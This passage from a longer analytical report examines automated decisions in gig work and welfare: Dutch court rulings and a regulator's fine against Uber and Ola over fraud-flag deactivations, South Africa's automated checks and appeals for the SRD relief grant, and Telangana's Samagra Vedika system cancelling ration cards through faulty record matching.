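In the deactivation case, which the Amsterdam District Court decided in March 2021, Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to end the driver's contract. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, point out that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. The drivers had not contested Uber's account, so the court found that people had made the decisions and that Uber did not have to explain the algorithm.

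The drivers could not easily contest it because they had no way of knowing what the team had done with their files. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports the union's complaint that workers had to prove a decision was automated before they could demand information about it.

On the same day, the court ruled against Ola on one point, the penalties its system deducted from drivers' earnings for rides it judged invalid. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* notes that the court relied on Ola's own description of the process, which showed that nobody looked at a case before the deduction. Ola therefore had to tell drivers the main criteria for the decision and the role those criteria played in it. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had previously ordered such an explanation. The court decided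 both this point and the deactivation case, which Uber won, by accepting each company's own account.

In a separate case in April 2021, the same court treated Uber's decisions as solely automated, gave the company a week to restore the accounts and awarded €3,536.89 in costs. The order covered five British drivers and one Dutch driver, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused of fraudulent activity* (2021). This was probably the case that the drivers won by default, which Brave New Europe's *The legal battle for Uber drivers’ data rights* describes as a dispute about facial recognition. A default judgment is little evidence of how Uber reviewed its cases, because nobody argued Uber's side.

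### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the deactivation ruling for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. This time the drivers disputed that anyone had meaningfully reviewed their cases.

Uber described its procedure in more detail. Software called ERAF looked for fraud by applying dozens of rules, so it sounds more like a conventional program than a machine-learning model. Two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud.

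This review sounds sensible, but the court wanted evidence that it had taken place. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the team worked in Kraków, and that Uber claimed at least one of its members had manually investigated every signal. Uber did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, or how they had influenced the result. The court saw no sign that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had based its decision on a conversation with a suspended driver.

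The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had infringed Article 22.

It is still unclear what the reviewers could see. The protocols told them to look beyond the software's output, but Uber did not show which other facts about these drivers they had considered. More data from the app, such as the route on a map, would have confirmed that a detour took place but not explained why. The driver or the passenger could have given the reason, but the team had apparently not asked the driver.

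The third driver lost the appeal because Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court found it plausible that a human had really been involved. An interviewer can read out the accusation and close the case whatever the driver replies, so an interview is not strong proof of real involvement. The interview did give the third driver a chance to answer, which the other three never had.

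Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It added that the rulings concerned only a few UK drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. Uber was right that the judgment did not show that all its deactivations were automated. But the court ruled against the company because it had not provided evidence that only it could have produced. The outcome might have been different if Uber had submitted dated notes in which its Kraków reviewers explained why they believed each accusation.

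### Questions that test a claim of human review

The gaps in Uber's evidence suggest what a driver, judge or regulator should ask a company that says a person reviewed its decision:

1. Did the reviewer look at the case before the decision took effect, or only afterwards?
2. Who was the reviewer, and what training and experience did they have?
3. What could the reviewer see apart from the program's output, and which of it did they use in this case?
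4. Did the person affected know the specific accusation, and could they answer it before the reviewer decided?
5. Did the reviewer have the authority to reject the program's result, and how often do the company's reviewers do so?
6. How many cases does each reviewer handle in a day?
7. What did the reviewer write down at the time, and does it give any reason beyond the program's flag?

The Court of Appeal's reasoning mainly concerned the reviewers' knowledge, their influence on the result and whether they had heard the driver. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the point about the reviewers' authority over the result also appears in draft guidance that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published for consultation in March 2025.

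Reviewers' workload played no visible part in the judgment, but it is easy to check. A reviewer who closes 100 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has an average of four and a half minutes for each, too little time to phone a driver and look into the answer.

The share of flags that reviewers reject also helps show whether their review is real. Suppose a team has confirmed all of its last 500 fraud flags. If 2% of the flags were wrong and the reviewers noticed half of those mistakes, they would have cleared about five drivers, and there would be less than a 1% chance that they cleared none. So either the software is almost never wrong, or the reviewers rarely find its mistakes. An outsider could find out which by investigating a random sample of the 500 cases from scratch.

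A company could answer some of these questions well and still run a poor review, for example by phoning every driver but reading from a script. The answers are harder to fake when they have to be consistent with each other, because a reviewer who supposedly interviews every driver cannot close 100 files a day.

### Prices, rides and ratings

The Court of Appeal ruled the same day in two linked cases about drivers' access to their data, one against Uber and one against Ola. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, counted five kinds of process that the court had classed as automated decisions under Article 22 across the three judgments: assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud.

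The finding on prices matters most for drivers who have not lost their accounts. One automated fare has a tiny effect, but the court considered the pricing system as a whole, because Uber applies it to every passenger and the successive fares determine a driver's income. If a driver makes 40 trips a week for 48 weeks a year, a formula change that cuts her pay by 50 cents a trip will cost her €960 over the year. In 2021 the district court had rejected a similar claim about how Uber matches drivers with passengers, because the drivers had not adequately explained why the effect was significant.

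According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three judgments, the companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and their weighting "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The EU's top court set a similar standard for credit scores in its Dun & Bradstreet ruling almost two years later. The drivers were also entitled to certain data in a form a computer can process, and WageIndicator reports that a PDF did not qualify.

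The court rejected the trade secret defence because withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary. Uber and Ola could protect their secrets by giving a partial explanation.

Metikoš welcomed this part of the judgments but criticised the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, the third driver, who had received a better review than the others, lost the right to know how the system had raised the suspicion.

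### A penalty of €4,000 a day

In October 2023, after the drivers had won in the Court of Appeal, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not obeyed the order to provide explanations to two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The court considered Uber's explanation to another driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

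ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Uber had sent the two drivers more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic. Uber had not disclosed the factors behind the automated decision or the software's logic. It also argued again that the decisions had not been automated, but the judge refused to reopen the question.

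Uber owed the drivers €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and the penalty would keep growing until Uber complied. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model. She believed the penalty could be enough of an incentive for Uber to comply, and she refused to cap it.

That may have been optimistic. A penalty of €4,000 a day is a large sum for two drivers, but Uber takes in that much in less than three seconds at its 2025 rate of about €44.5 billion a year. If Uber believed that disclosure would harm its business, it could have considered about €1.5 million a year a cheap way to avoid it.

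### The fine of nearly €825 million

A separate complaint from France led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The CNIL passed the case to the AP because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced on 21 August, the AP fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR.

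The AP found that Uber committed two violations by making solely automated decisions with significant effects on drivers and by not telling them enough about this. The AP's decision covers 2018 to 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the decision concerned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The software flagged drivers for suspected fraud such as taking an unnecessary detour to increase the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them.

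The AP found that no human had been involved at all, so it did not have to judge the quality of a review, as the Court of Appeal had done. The fine covers suspensions that took effect before anyone had looked at the accusation, whereas the court case was about the final decision to end a driver's contract. A driver who normally earns €120 a day through Uber loses €600 in a five-day suspension, even if a reviewer then clears her.

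Uber called the fine disproportionate. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's defence that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. Uber also denied ever having automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. But The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber told a Dutch news site it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. That is hard to reconcile with its denial, unless the statement to the news site was loosely worded.

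Uber argued that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the years in question and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total, so outsiders can't tell how many people the fine relates to. The AP calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, and it comes to about 1.85% of worldwide annual turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The fine looks excessive when divided by 126, at about €6.5 million per driver.

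Uber has appealed, and it is still contesting two earlier fines, of €10 million and €290 million, that arose from the same French complaint. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the value of all GDPR fines. The AP accepts that Uber has stopped the practices it was fined for.

### Uber's present safeguards

Uber says its current policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. According to Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation about its American business, support agents manually review every report from a customer, and Uber may place the driver's account on temporary hold. The company aims to warn drivers that their account is at risk, and to tell them the reason for a deactivation and how to dispute it, but it promises the warning and the reason only "whenever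 possible".

An undated Uber job advert for fraud reviewers in Kraków partly shows who the reviewers are. Case-by-case reviews of accounts make up 90% of the work. Six months' experience in fraud or compliance investigations is "a big plus", so applicants apparently don't need it. This seems reasonable for a junior post if the training is good, but the advert isn't evidence about who reviewed the four drivers' cases years earlier.

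In April 2021, an international transport workers' union complained about Uber to the Dutch contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business. The contact point mediates disputes but cannot order a company to do anything. According to the OECD, it found in May 2025 that Uber's deactivation practices had fallen short on transparency, non-discrimination and effective grievance mechanisms. The complaint covered countries including India, Nigeria and Uruguay, where drivers cannot generally rely on the GDPR.

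### What enforcement took

All the drivers had help. The ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group directed by James Farrar, supported the British and Portuguese claims. Farrar and another driver, Yaseen Aslam, had already won a case in the UK Supreme Court over Uber drivers' employment rights. Ekker specialised in this kind of claim, and a London barrister, Jacob Turner, advised on comparative law.

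Worker Info Exchange also set out to build a data trust, in which workers pool the data that companies hold on them. It helps drivers request their data, which they receive directly and can then choose to contribute. One driver's file may show a strange accusation or a drop in earnings, but it can't show whether the software flags many drivers for the same harmless behaviour. With a few hundred files, somebody could look for that pattern.

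The GDPR gives the right of access to individuals, and Uber argued that the drivers were abusing it by making requests as a group. The district court rejected this argument in 2021 and, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*, confirmed that unions and others may set up a data trust. The drivers also did not have to justify their requests. In the Ola case, the judge held that drivers could ask for their data even if they also wanted it as evidence for another lawsuit.

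Even with this support, the drivers who sued in October 2020 were still trying to get an explanation three years later, and the French complaint took six years to lead to the fine. A driver who had lost her income would have had to find other work in the meantime, and an explanation in 2023 would have been of little use to her.

The AP can investigate a whole system at once, but it has rarely fined anyone. Between 2018 and 2023, 0.03% of Dutch cases led to a fine, according to European figures cited by PPC Land. Many people who could complain also don't know their rights. In an AP survey published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

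Several groups are now suing on behalf of many drivers or preparing to. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, plans a class action for compensation from Uber, which the fine does not provide. The foundation WIE International has brought a collective action in the Netherlands over how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the foundation argues that both processes breach Article 22 because no human takes part, and that none of the article's exceptions applies.

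## South Africa's relief grant and its automated appeals

The South African government says computers have to check claims for its relief grant because its staff could never do so for 15 million people a month. When somebody appeals against a refusal, the same computer checks run again.

The Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have less than R624 a month in income or financial support. The food poverty line, below which a person cannot afford enough food, is R855, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026). The government introduced the grant in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and has renewed it every year, most recently until 31 March 2027, according to Press Portal's *IEJ And #PayTheGrants Challenge Government Over Barriers Blocking Access To SRD Grant* (2026). About 8.5 million people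 receive it, and it is the only state grant available to able-bodied adults of working age.

The institute, a South African think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued the government over the grant in 2023. Much of the published evidence about the checks therefore comes from one side of a lawsuit, although the state disputed little of it.

### How the agency checks a claim

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepts applications for this grant only online. Each month it looks for the applicant's name in government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance, student aid, prison and government payroll records (Institute for Economic Justice, 2025). An applicant listed as an employee or a funded student can lose that month's grant.

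SASSA also asks the applicant's bank how much money came into the account that month, and refuses the claim if the total is above R624.

This is automated matching with a fixed threshold, without machine learning. SASSA separately profiles applicants for "fraud risk" and requires those it flags to prove their identity through facial recognition. The institute calls that profiling predictive, so it may use a statistical model, but the profiling does not determine whether a person has too much money to qualify.

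### A transfer from a sister

Nomsa, an invented applicant, is 27, has no work and lives with her mother. In May, the only money that enters her account is R800 from her sister for shoes and the bus fare to a job interview.

The bank check finds R800, and SASSA refuses her May grant because it has identified an "alternative income source". She can't tell from this phrase which payment caused the problem. She has 90 days to appeal, again online. She picks a reason from a list on the form and then waits up to 90 days for a text message, as Westerdale describes in *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant appeals*. She can't attach her sister's message or the invitation to the interview. The grant's regulations bar any evidence she did not give SASSA when she applied, and the application form has no place for extra documents.

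Her appeal goes to an independent tribunal appointed by the social development minister. The tribunal relies on the same bank data, which still show R800, so she loses.

Every record in Nomsa's case is correct. She did receive R800, but it was a gift and should not have been counted as income. Her neighbour stopped drawing unemployment insurance in February, but the fund still lists him. If he persuades the fund to update its list before the tribunal checks it, he can win his appeal without submitting any evidence. Nomsa can't win this way because she has no record to correct.

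The check also covers only one month at a time. If nothing else reaches Nomsa's account in June and July, her income will average R267 a month from May to July, well under the limit. She should receive the June and July grants, but she will still have lost May's.

Cases like hers seem to be common. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed adults with incomes under R1,634 a month who had missed the grant at least once between December 2023 and February 2024. SASSA attributed 71% of its refusals to "alternative income". The researchers classified 230 transfers that had caused people to fail the bank check. In 170 (74%), the money was a gift or one-off help, or belonged to somebody else. One woman's mother sewed clothes for church members, who paid into the daughter's account. About 32 were pay for work.

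The researchers work for the institute and relied on people's own accounts of their finances. Their sample consisted of people who had missed the grant, so the results can't show how often SASSA refuses eligible applicants overall. But respondents had little to gain by making up details such as a mother's sewing business, and the pattern is what one would expect from a check that adds up deposits regardless of what they were for.

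The same survey shows smaller mistakes like the neighbour's. In an average month, SASSA refused 13 respondents because the student aid scheme listed them, although no respondents received student aid. It also refused a few on the grounds that they were under 18, although all of them were adults.

### The rules of 2021 and 2022

The government tightened the system in August 2021, as Judge Leonard Twala (2025) set out in the High Court's judgment on the case. The minister issued directives that created the electronic appeal, barred new evidence from it, and introduced an income threshold of R595 that applied only on appeal.

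On 22 April 2022 the minister replaced the emergency rules with regulations under the Social Assistance Act that appeared permanent. Applicants now had to apply electronically, although the original directives had also allowed other methods. The income threshold fell from R595 to R350. If bank data and a government database conflicted about a person's means, the bank data prevailed.

That last rule made some sense, because bank records show what happened last month and the databases could be a year or two old. It ought to help Nomsa's neighbour, whose account would show no insurance payments. But it gives the most weight to the bank check, which can't distinguish a gift from a wage. Twala also thought neither check was accurate enough to settle a conflict.

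Applications fell from more than 15.8 million in March 2022 to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The bank check may not be the only cause, because the government cut the income threshold at the same time. It also made the grant payable only on applications made from 1 April 2022, so earlier applicants apparently had to apply again, and some may have missed the change.

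SASSA approved 69% of applications in both March and April. Fewer people got the grant in April because fewer applied, not because the checks rejected a larger share. The new rules may have deterred people or stopped them at the online form, and some may have known that they earned more than R350. By March 2023 the approval rate had dropped to about 59%, with 8.3 million approvals from 14 million applications. That later fall fits the complaints about the checks better, although the minister had by then raised the limit from R350 to R624 to settle a court case brought by Black Sash, a civil rights organisation.

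### The High Court judgment of January 2025

Twala heard the institute's case in October 2024 and decided it on 23 January 2025. The groups had filed statements from 79 people whom the system had excluded, and the state did not answer them.

The state's lawyers conceded that the appeal procedure was too narrow and should allow new evidence and a complete rehearing. Treasury, which had joined the case to defend the budget, used the promise of a wider appeal as an argument for keeping the checks, saying it would correct the bank check's wrongful exclusions. That argument depended on an appeal that did not yet exist, and SASSA had by then been refusing people under the narrow procedure for more than three years.

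Twala doubted that even a wide appeal would be enough, because the wait between the application and the result would harm people who needed the money for food. He preferred to correct the first decision, starting with the meaning of "income".

SASSA had treated any money that reached an applicant's account as income or financial support. Twala held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular money the person is legally entitled to, such as maintenance from someone who has a duty to pay it. Neither term covers Nomsa's R800. If a sister sent her R700 every month, that would probably not disqualify her either, because Nomsa would have no legal right to the money.

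Treasury objected that this reading would add up to R60 billion a year to the grant's cost, enough to pay about 13.5 million more people at R370 a month. The government estimates that 18.3 million people have incomes low enough to qualify, only about 10 million more than now receive the grant. Paying the additional people would cost around R43 billion a year, still more than the whole grant costs today. Twala called the state's calculations highly speculative and held that saving money did not justify excluding people who were entitled to help.

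The court then made these orders:

- SASSA must accept applications at its offices as well as online.
- "Income" and "financial support" have the meanings Twala gave them.
- The regulations that authorise the database and bank checks are invalid.
- People who appeal may submit new evidence. Twala achieved this by deleting the word "not" from the regulation.
- The state may not stop paying successful applicants because the year's budget has run out. It must also produce a plan within four months to deal with late and missing payments.
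- The limits of R624 and R370 are invalid, and the minister must produce a plan to raise them.

Twala rejected part of the claim. The groups wanted him to strike out questions on the application form about gifts and help from relatives. He found the questions legitimate because SASSA may ask about money without counting it as income. He also accepted that a grant of this size needs protection against fraud.

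He was much harsher about the state's motives, finding that the checks were meant to reduce the number of people who got the grant. Treasury denied this, saying it only wanted to exclude people who did not qualify. An outsider can't easily tell who is right. The effect on someone like Nomsa is the same either way, but the motive affects whether officials would want to fix the appeals process if they could.

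The judgment removes the two automated checks, which leaves SASSA with the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire under the regulations. By deleting "not", the order lets Nomsa submit her sister's message, but it does not say who must read the message or by when.

### The hearing of 25 August 2026

The state had served its notice of appeal by 11 April 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal in Bloemfontein heard the case 16 months later. Treasury's counsel, Gilbert Marcus, said that the state could not afford more, and that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to decide how to spend money. He put the cost of the groups' demands at R93 billion or more a year. (Press reports differ on the upper figure, which was either R109 billion or R139 billion.)

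According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the social development department, argued that with about 15 million people on the system, a process requiring human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis". He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected.

The judges were sceptical about the online form. Pieter Meyer asked why officials could not help people who did not even have the money for a mobile phone. Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks at SASSA offices, and the groups' counsel, Jason Brickhill, replied that the kiosks were only a pilot at some offices. The department had argued in its written case that complaints from applicants on the platform X showed that people could get online, but those complaints are little evidence about people who can't.

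The Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court, asked the judges to require individual, intelligible reasons for automated refusals of support. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* explains that the Center's lawyers wanted to contribute knowledge of how algorithms work. They argued that the law still applies to decisions made by machines. The EU's top court reasoned similarly about credit scores.

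*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Brickhill said database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants, and that 99% of a million appeals a month failed. He called the 99% failure rate a "massive red flag".

The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled on 25 November, when the department said it could not finalise its policy on basic income support until the court did (Damons 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

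### Where the 33% comes from

The figure dates from 2021. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023) states that the databases have excluded "up to a third of eligible applicants" and links to a working paper, Goldman (2021), *Simulation of options to replace the special COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress grant*. Twala's judgment contains a very similar estimate from an October 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, and a team at the Treasury itself. SRD officials had told the researchers that the employment data were one to two years old. Because people in South Africa often move in and out of work, the researchers thought this implied a false rejection rate of 35%, or about 4.5 million of the 13 million people who qualified.

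The estimate is inferred from the age of the data, and nobody had checked it by investigating a sample of refusals. It also describes an earlier system. In 2021 the grant was for unemployed people, so an old employment record could be enough to exclude someone. The government dropped the unemployment condition in April 2022, and by the time of the survey most refusals came from the bank check. The rate could now be lower or higher than a third.

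A third of *eligible* applicants is a smaller group than the third of all applicants that Brickhill was reported as describing, and neither figure is the share of database entries that are wrong. Whatever the exact figure, both sides accepted before Twala that the databases were unreliable, and he thought it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date.

### Where the 99% comes from

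The second figure has better support, including from the state. The institute reported in its 2023 synopsis that between 0.5% and 0.83% of the appeals lodged each month from July to October 2022 succeeded. Westerdale reports that the department said in September 2024 that it had approved about 112,000 appeals in the previous financial year, or around 2% of roughly 10 million. If both numbers cover the same period, the true share is closer to 1.1%, and the department overstated its approval rate by nearly a factor of two.

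The tribunal's statistics on the number of appeals appear in a minister's written reply to Parliament, published by the People's Assembly. By 30 September 2022 the tribunal had received 3,595,147 appeals about the grant for the months of April to July:

| Month of the refused grant | Appeals received by 30 September 2022 |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | 1,165,369 |
| May 2022 | 1,297,776 |
| June 2022 | 516,442 |
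| July 2022 | 588,401 |

The four monthly figures add up to about 27,000 less than the total. The July figure was also incomplete, because people still had time to appeal. The table still supports Brickhill's figure of a million a month for April and May. The same reply put appeals about other grants at 2,591.

John Mokoele, who directs appeals at the department, attributed the low success rate to better validation, which he told Westerdale had exposed many people who did not qualify. That may be true of some appellants, but it doesn't explain why, according to the institute's synopsis, all of the 1.2 to 1.5 million monthly appeals against refusals based on means failed. If SASSA had been right in 999 of every 1,000 such cases, a working review would still have found more than a thousand mistakes each month. Finding none suggests that the procedure can't produce a different answer. As with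 any overturn rate, the figure depends on what the reviewers were able to look at.

Howson and colleagues found that 84% of applicants had appealed at least once, and that 5.3% had ever won. This can be consistent with a success rate of 1% per appeal because people can appeal against every monthly refusal. Someone who appeals five times with a 1% chance each time has about a 5% chance of winning at least once.

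One interviewee had never appealed, after hearing from others that appealing changed nothing. Men, people with patchy internet access and people who had applied on someone else's phone were less likely to appeal.

### How much human work the orders would take

Van Eeden's claim about paralysis is partly right. Spending ten minutes a month checking each of 15 million people would take officials 2.5 million hours a month, or about 18,000 full-time staff. Nobody could recruit that many quickly, and applicants would go unpaid in the meantime.

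The groups had not asked for that, however. Brickhill told the court that the order on in-person applications affects only new applicants, and only the minority who can't apply online. In early 2025, SASSA received about 80,000 new applications a month (GroundUp, *SASSA gets about 80,000 new SRD grant applications each month*). If a quarter of those were made at an office and each took half an hour, SASSA would need about 73 more staff. More people would probably apply in person once word got around, since the survey found eligible people who had never applied because they had no device or did not know how. Even four times as many in-person applications would take fewer than 300 staff nationwide.

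His argument is stronger against the other part of the judgment, which removes the automated checks. Van Eeden said that payments would stop while the department redesigned the programme. Twala's order does not replace the checks with anything, and an applicant's declaration is easy to falsify. The Supreme Court of Appeal might therefore agree with Twala about income but still keep some form of bank check, with a different rule for what counts as income.

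### What an appeal could look like

If a reviewer costs the state R300,000 a year, an illustrative salary, and works 1,650 hours, a two-hour review costs about R364, almost as much as the R370 in dispute. At a million appeals a month, the tribunal would need about 14,500 reviewers at a cost of R4.4 billion a year, roughly what the state would spend paying every appellant the R370.

This is the strongest argument for automation, and it rules out the careful individual hearing one would want for a dismissal or a university degree. A short review is still possible. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs R30, so twelve million reviews a year would take about 1,200 reviewers and R364 million, roughly 1% of the grant's current cost of R38 billion. In ten minutes, a reviewer could read Nomsa's one-line explanation, look at the payment and its sender, and check whether anything similar had arrived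 in earlier months.

Several changes would cut the number of cases that need even ten minutes:

1. SASSA could ask before refusing. A text message such as "R800 reached your account on 12 May. What was it for?" would give Nomsa the chance to answer while the decision was still open. This would also meet Twala's worry about delay.
2. The program could compare several months. A single deposit followed by two empty months is not regular money, and a computer can see this as well as a person can.
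3. A corrected record could stay corrected. If Nomsa's neighbour shows once that his insurance has ended, SASSA could apply that to every later month, where at present he may have to win the same argument again in June and July.
4. The tribunal could investigate a random sample of refusals each month, which would produce the error rate that both sides in the lawsuit lacked.

If these steps halved the number of appeals that need a person, about 600 reviewers could handle the rest.

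These measures have drawbacks. SASSA would have to see individual payments, which is more intrusive than seeing a monthly total, and the people it monitors are too poor to refuse. The comparison over several months would fail for casual workers, whose real wages can arrive as a single deposit. People would also learn which explanations succeed, and an employer who pays by phone transfer could easily label wages as a gift. If a tenth of the 12 million appeals were false and succeeded, the state would lose about R444 million a year, more than the reviewers would cost. Random investigations would deter some false appeals, though penalties have little effect on people who have no money.

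Paying people until their appeals end, as American courts required for Medicaid, would be harder in South Africa. It would cost R4.4 billion a year if a million people appealed each month. Everyone refused would then have a reason to appeal, and with about 6.5 million people on the system but unpaid, the cost could approach R29 billion a year. A quick decision is the more realistic protection, because a month's food money that arrives 90 days late comes too late to buy that month's food.

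### An appeal system that works would cost more in grants

Hiring more reviewers would cost less than paying everyone who is entitled to the grant. The government budgets for about 8.5 million recipients but estimates that 18.3 million people qualify. If refusals and appeals became accurate, and people heard that applying was worthwhile, spending would exceed the budget. An agency in this position has little reason to improve its appeals, even if all its staff are honest and would like to.

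Marcus argued that the state has to choose between grants and other needs, and that judges are badly placed to make that choice. This is a serious objection to the orders on the grant's size and threshold, but a much weaker defence of the appeals procedure. Brickhill replied that a government that can't afford to pay everyone should change the eligibility criteria openly. Parliament and the public could then debate a lower limit, and applicants could tell whether they met it. Under the present checks, two equally poor people can get different results because one has a sister who sent money for an interview. He also pointed out that counting such money gives people a reason to refuse help to qualify.

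The outcome will affect other grants too. According to the institute's June 2026 statement, Treasury's budget conditions require SASSA to introduce similar bank and database checks for the grants to children, disabled people and older people. If these checks lead to refusals at a similar rate, the tribunal will receive far more than the 2,591 appeals it counted in 2022 about grants other than the relief grant, and most of the people appealing will have no other income while they wait.

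## Cancelled ration cards in Telangana, India

Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, cancelled nearly two million ration cards. In 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to send officials to recheck the cancelled cards in person, whether or not the families had complained. In South Africa, by contrast, people who appeal against a refusal get the same computer checks again.

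A ration card lets a poor household buy subsidised grain. A family in a town qualifies if it earns less than 200,000 rupees a year (about $2,400), owns no four-wheeled vehicle or business, and has no member in a regular job. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, and her late husband could buy up to 12 kg of rice a month at one rupee a kilo, when the market price was about 40 rupees. Her case comes from the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation that Al Jazeera published that January.

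### How a stranger's car ends up on a family's record

Since 2016 the state has checked these conditions with Samagra Vedika, a system supplied by Posidex Technologies. The state first built it for the Hyderabad police, who used it to profile people of interest. Samagra Vedika searches up to 30 government databases for records of a household's members, and tags the household as ineligible if any record shows that it fails a condition.

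The databases often have no identity number in common, and clerks spell the same name in different ways. Amnesty International (2024), in a technical account of the system, explains how software gets around this with a technique called entity resolution:

1. The program cleans the records and discards pairs that obviously belong to different people. The state had over 380 million records, far too many to compare each one with all the others.
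2. It scores the remaining pairs by similarity. Samagra Vedika appears to use names and addresses and, where a database has them, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names.
3. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as the same person and groups their records into one profile.

Samagra Vedika uses machine learning for the matching, though its exact design is secret. A fixed rule disqualifies families that have a car.

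Suppose a program gives up to 50 points for similar names and up to 30 for similar addresses (these numbers are invented). The vehicle register has no dates of birth.

| Pair of records | Name | Address | Score | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rickshaw puller, and a car owner with a similar name on the next street | 40 | 28 | 85% | Two people |
| A cardholder, and the car he registered before he moved house | 46 | 10 | 70% | One person |

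With a threshold of 80%, the program wrongly links the rickshaw puller to a stranger's car and fails to link the real car owner to his own. A threshold of 65% would catch the owner but link many more people to strangers' cars, while 90% would clear the rickshaw puller but miss more owners. No threshold gets both pairs right, but adding dates of birth to the vehicle register probably would.

Amnesty International argues that governments are tempted to accept too many wrong matches, because a system bought to save money has to find enough fraud to justify its cost. Amnesty infers this from incentives, since outsiders don't know what matching threshold the state chose.

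### Bismillah Bee's car

Bee is 67 and earns a living by peeling garlic. Thirteen people in her family share three rooms. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016, and officials took more than four years to decide on her application for a new one. They refused it in 2021 because her husband, Syed Ali, supposedly owned a car. He was a rickshaw puller with cancer, and died that year. The system had matched him with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

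Bee says that no official came to her house. A Hyderabad charity, ASEEM, helped her find the car's registration number and, through it, the real owner. When she showed officials this evidence, they agreed that the match, the only reason they had given for refusing her, was wrong. They then refused her again, saying that the family's income was too high, which was untrue according to the Pulitzer Center article.

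Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule Samagra Vedika, but not to accept its result. *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, an account by the Reporters' Collective journalists who investigated the system, reports that officials in several states said they follow the algorithm because "people lie and hide their wealth". An official who believes this will give little weight to a family's denial that it is wealthy.

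Bee and at least four other women went to the Telangana High Court. In November 2023 it found two of them eligible, but they had to wait until the state next issued new cards. One of the two was Maher Bee, who had also been refused a card over a car, though her husband can't drive because polio paralysed his left leg. She told the reporters that she buys ration rice from dealers who divert it from the scheme, at ten rupees a kilo instead of three. The refusal therefore added to the demand for diverted rice, a fraud that the state wanted to stop.

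Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024. Replacing 12 kg of cheap rice a month at market prices for seven years would have cost her about 39,000 rupees, more than two months' income for a family at the urban income limit.

### 1.86 million cancellations without notice

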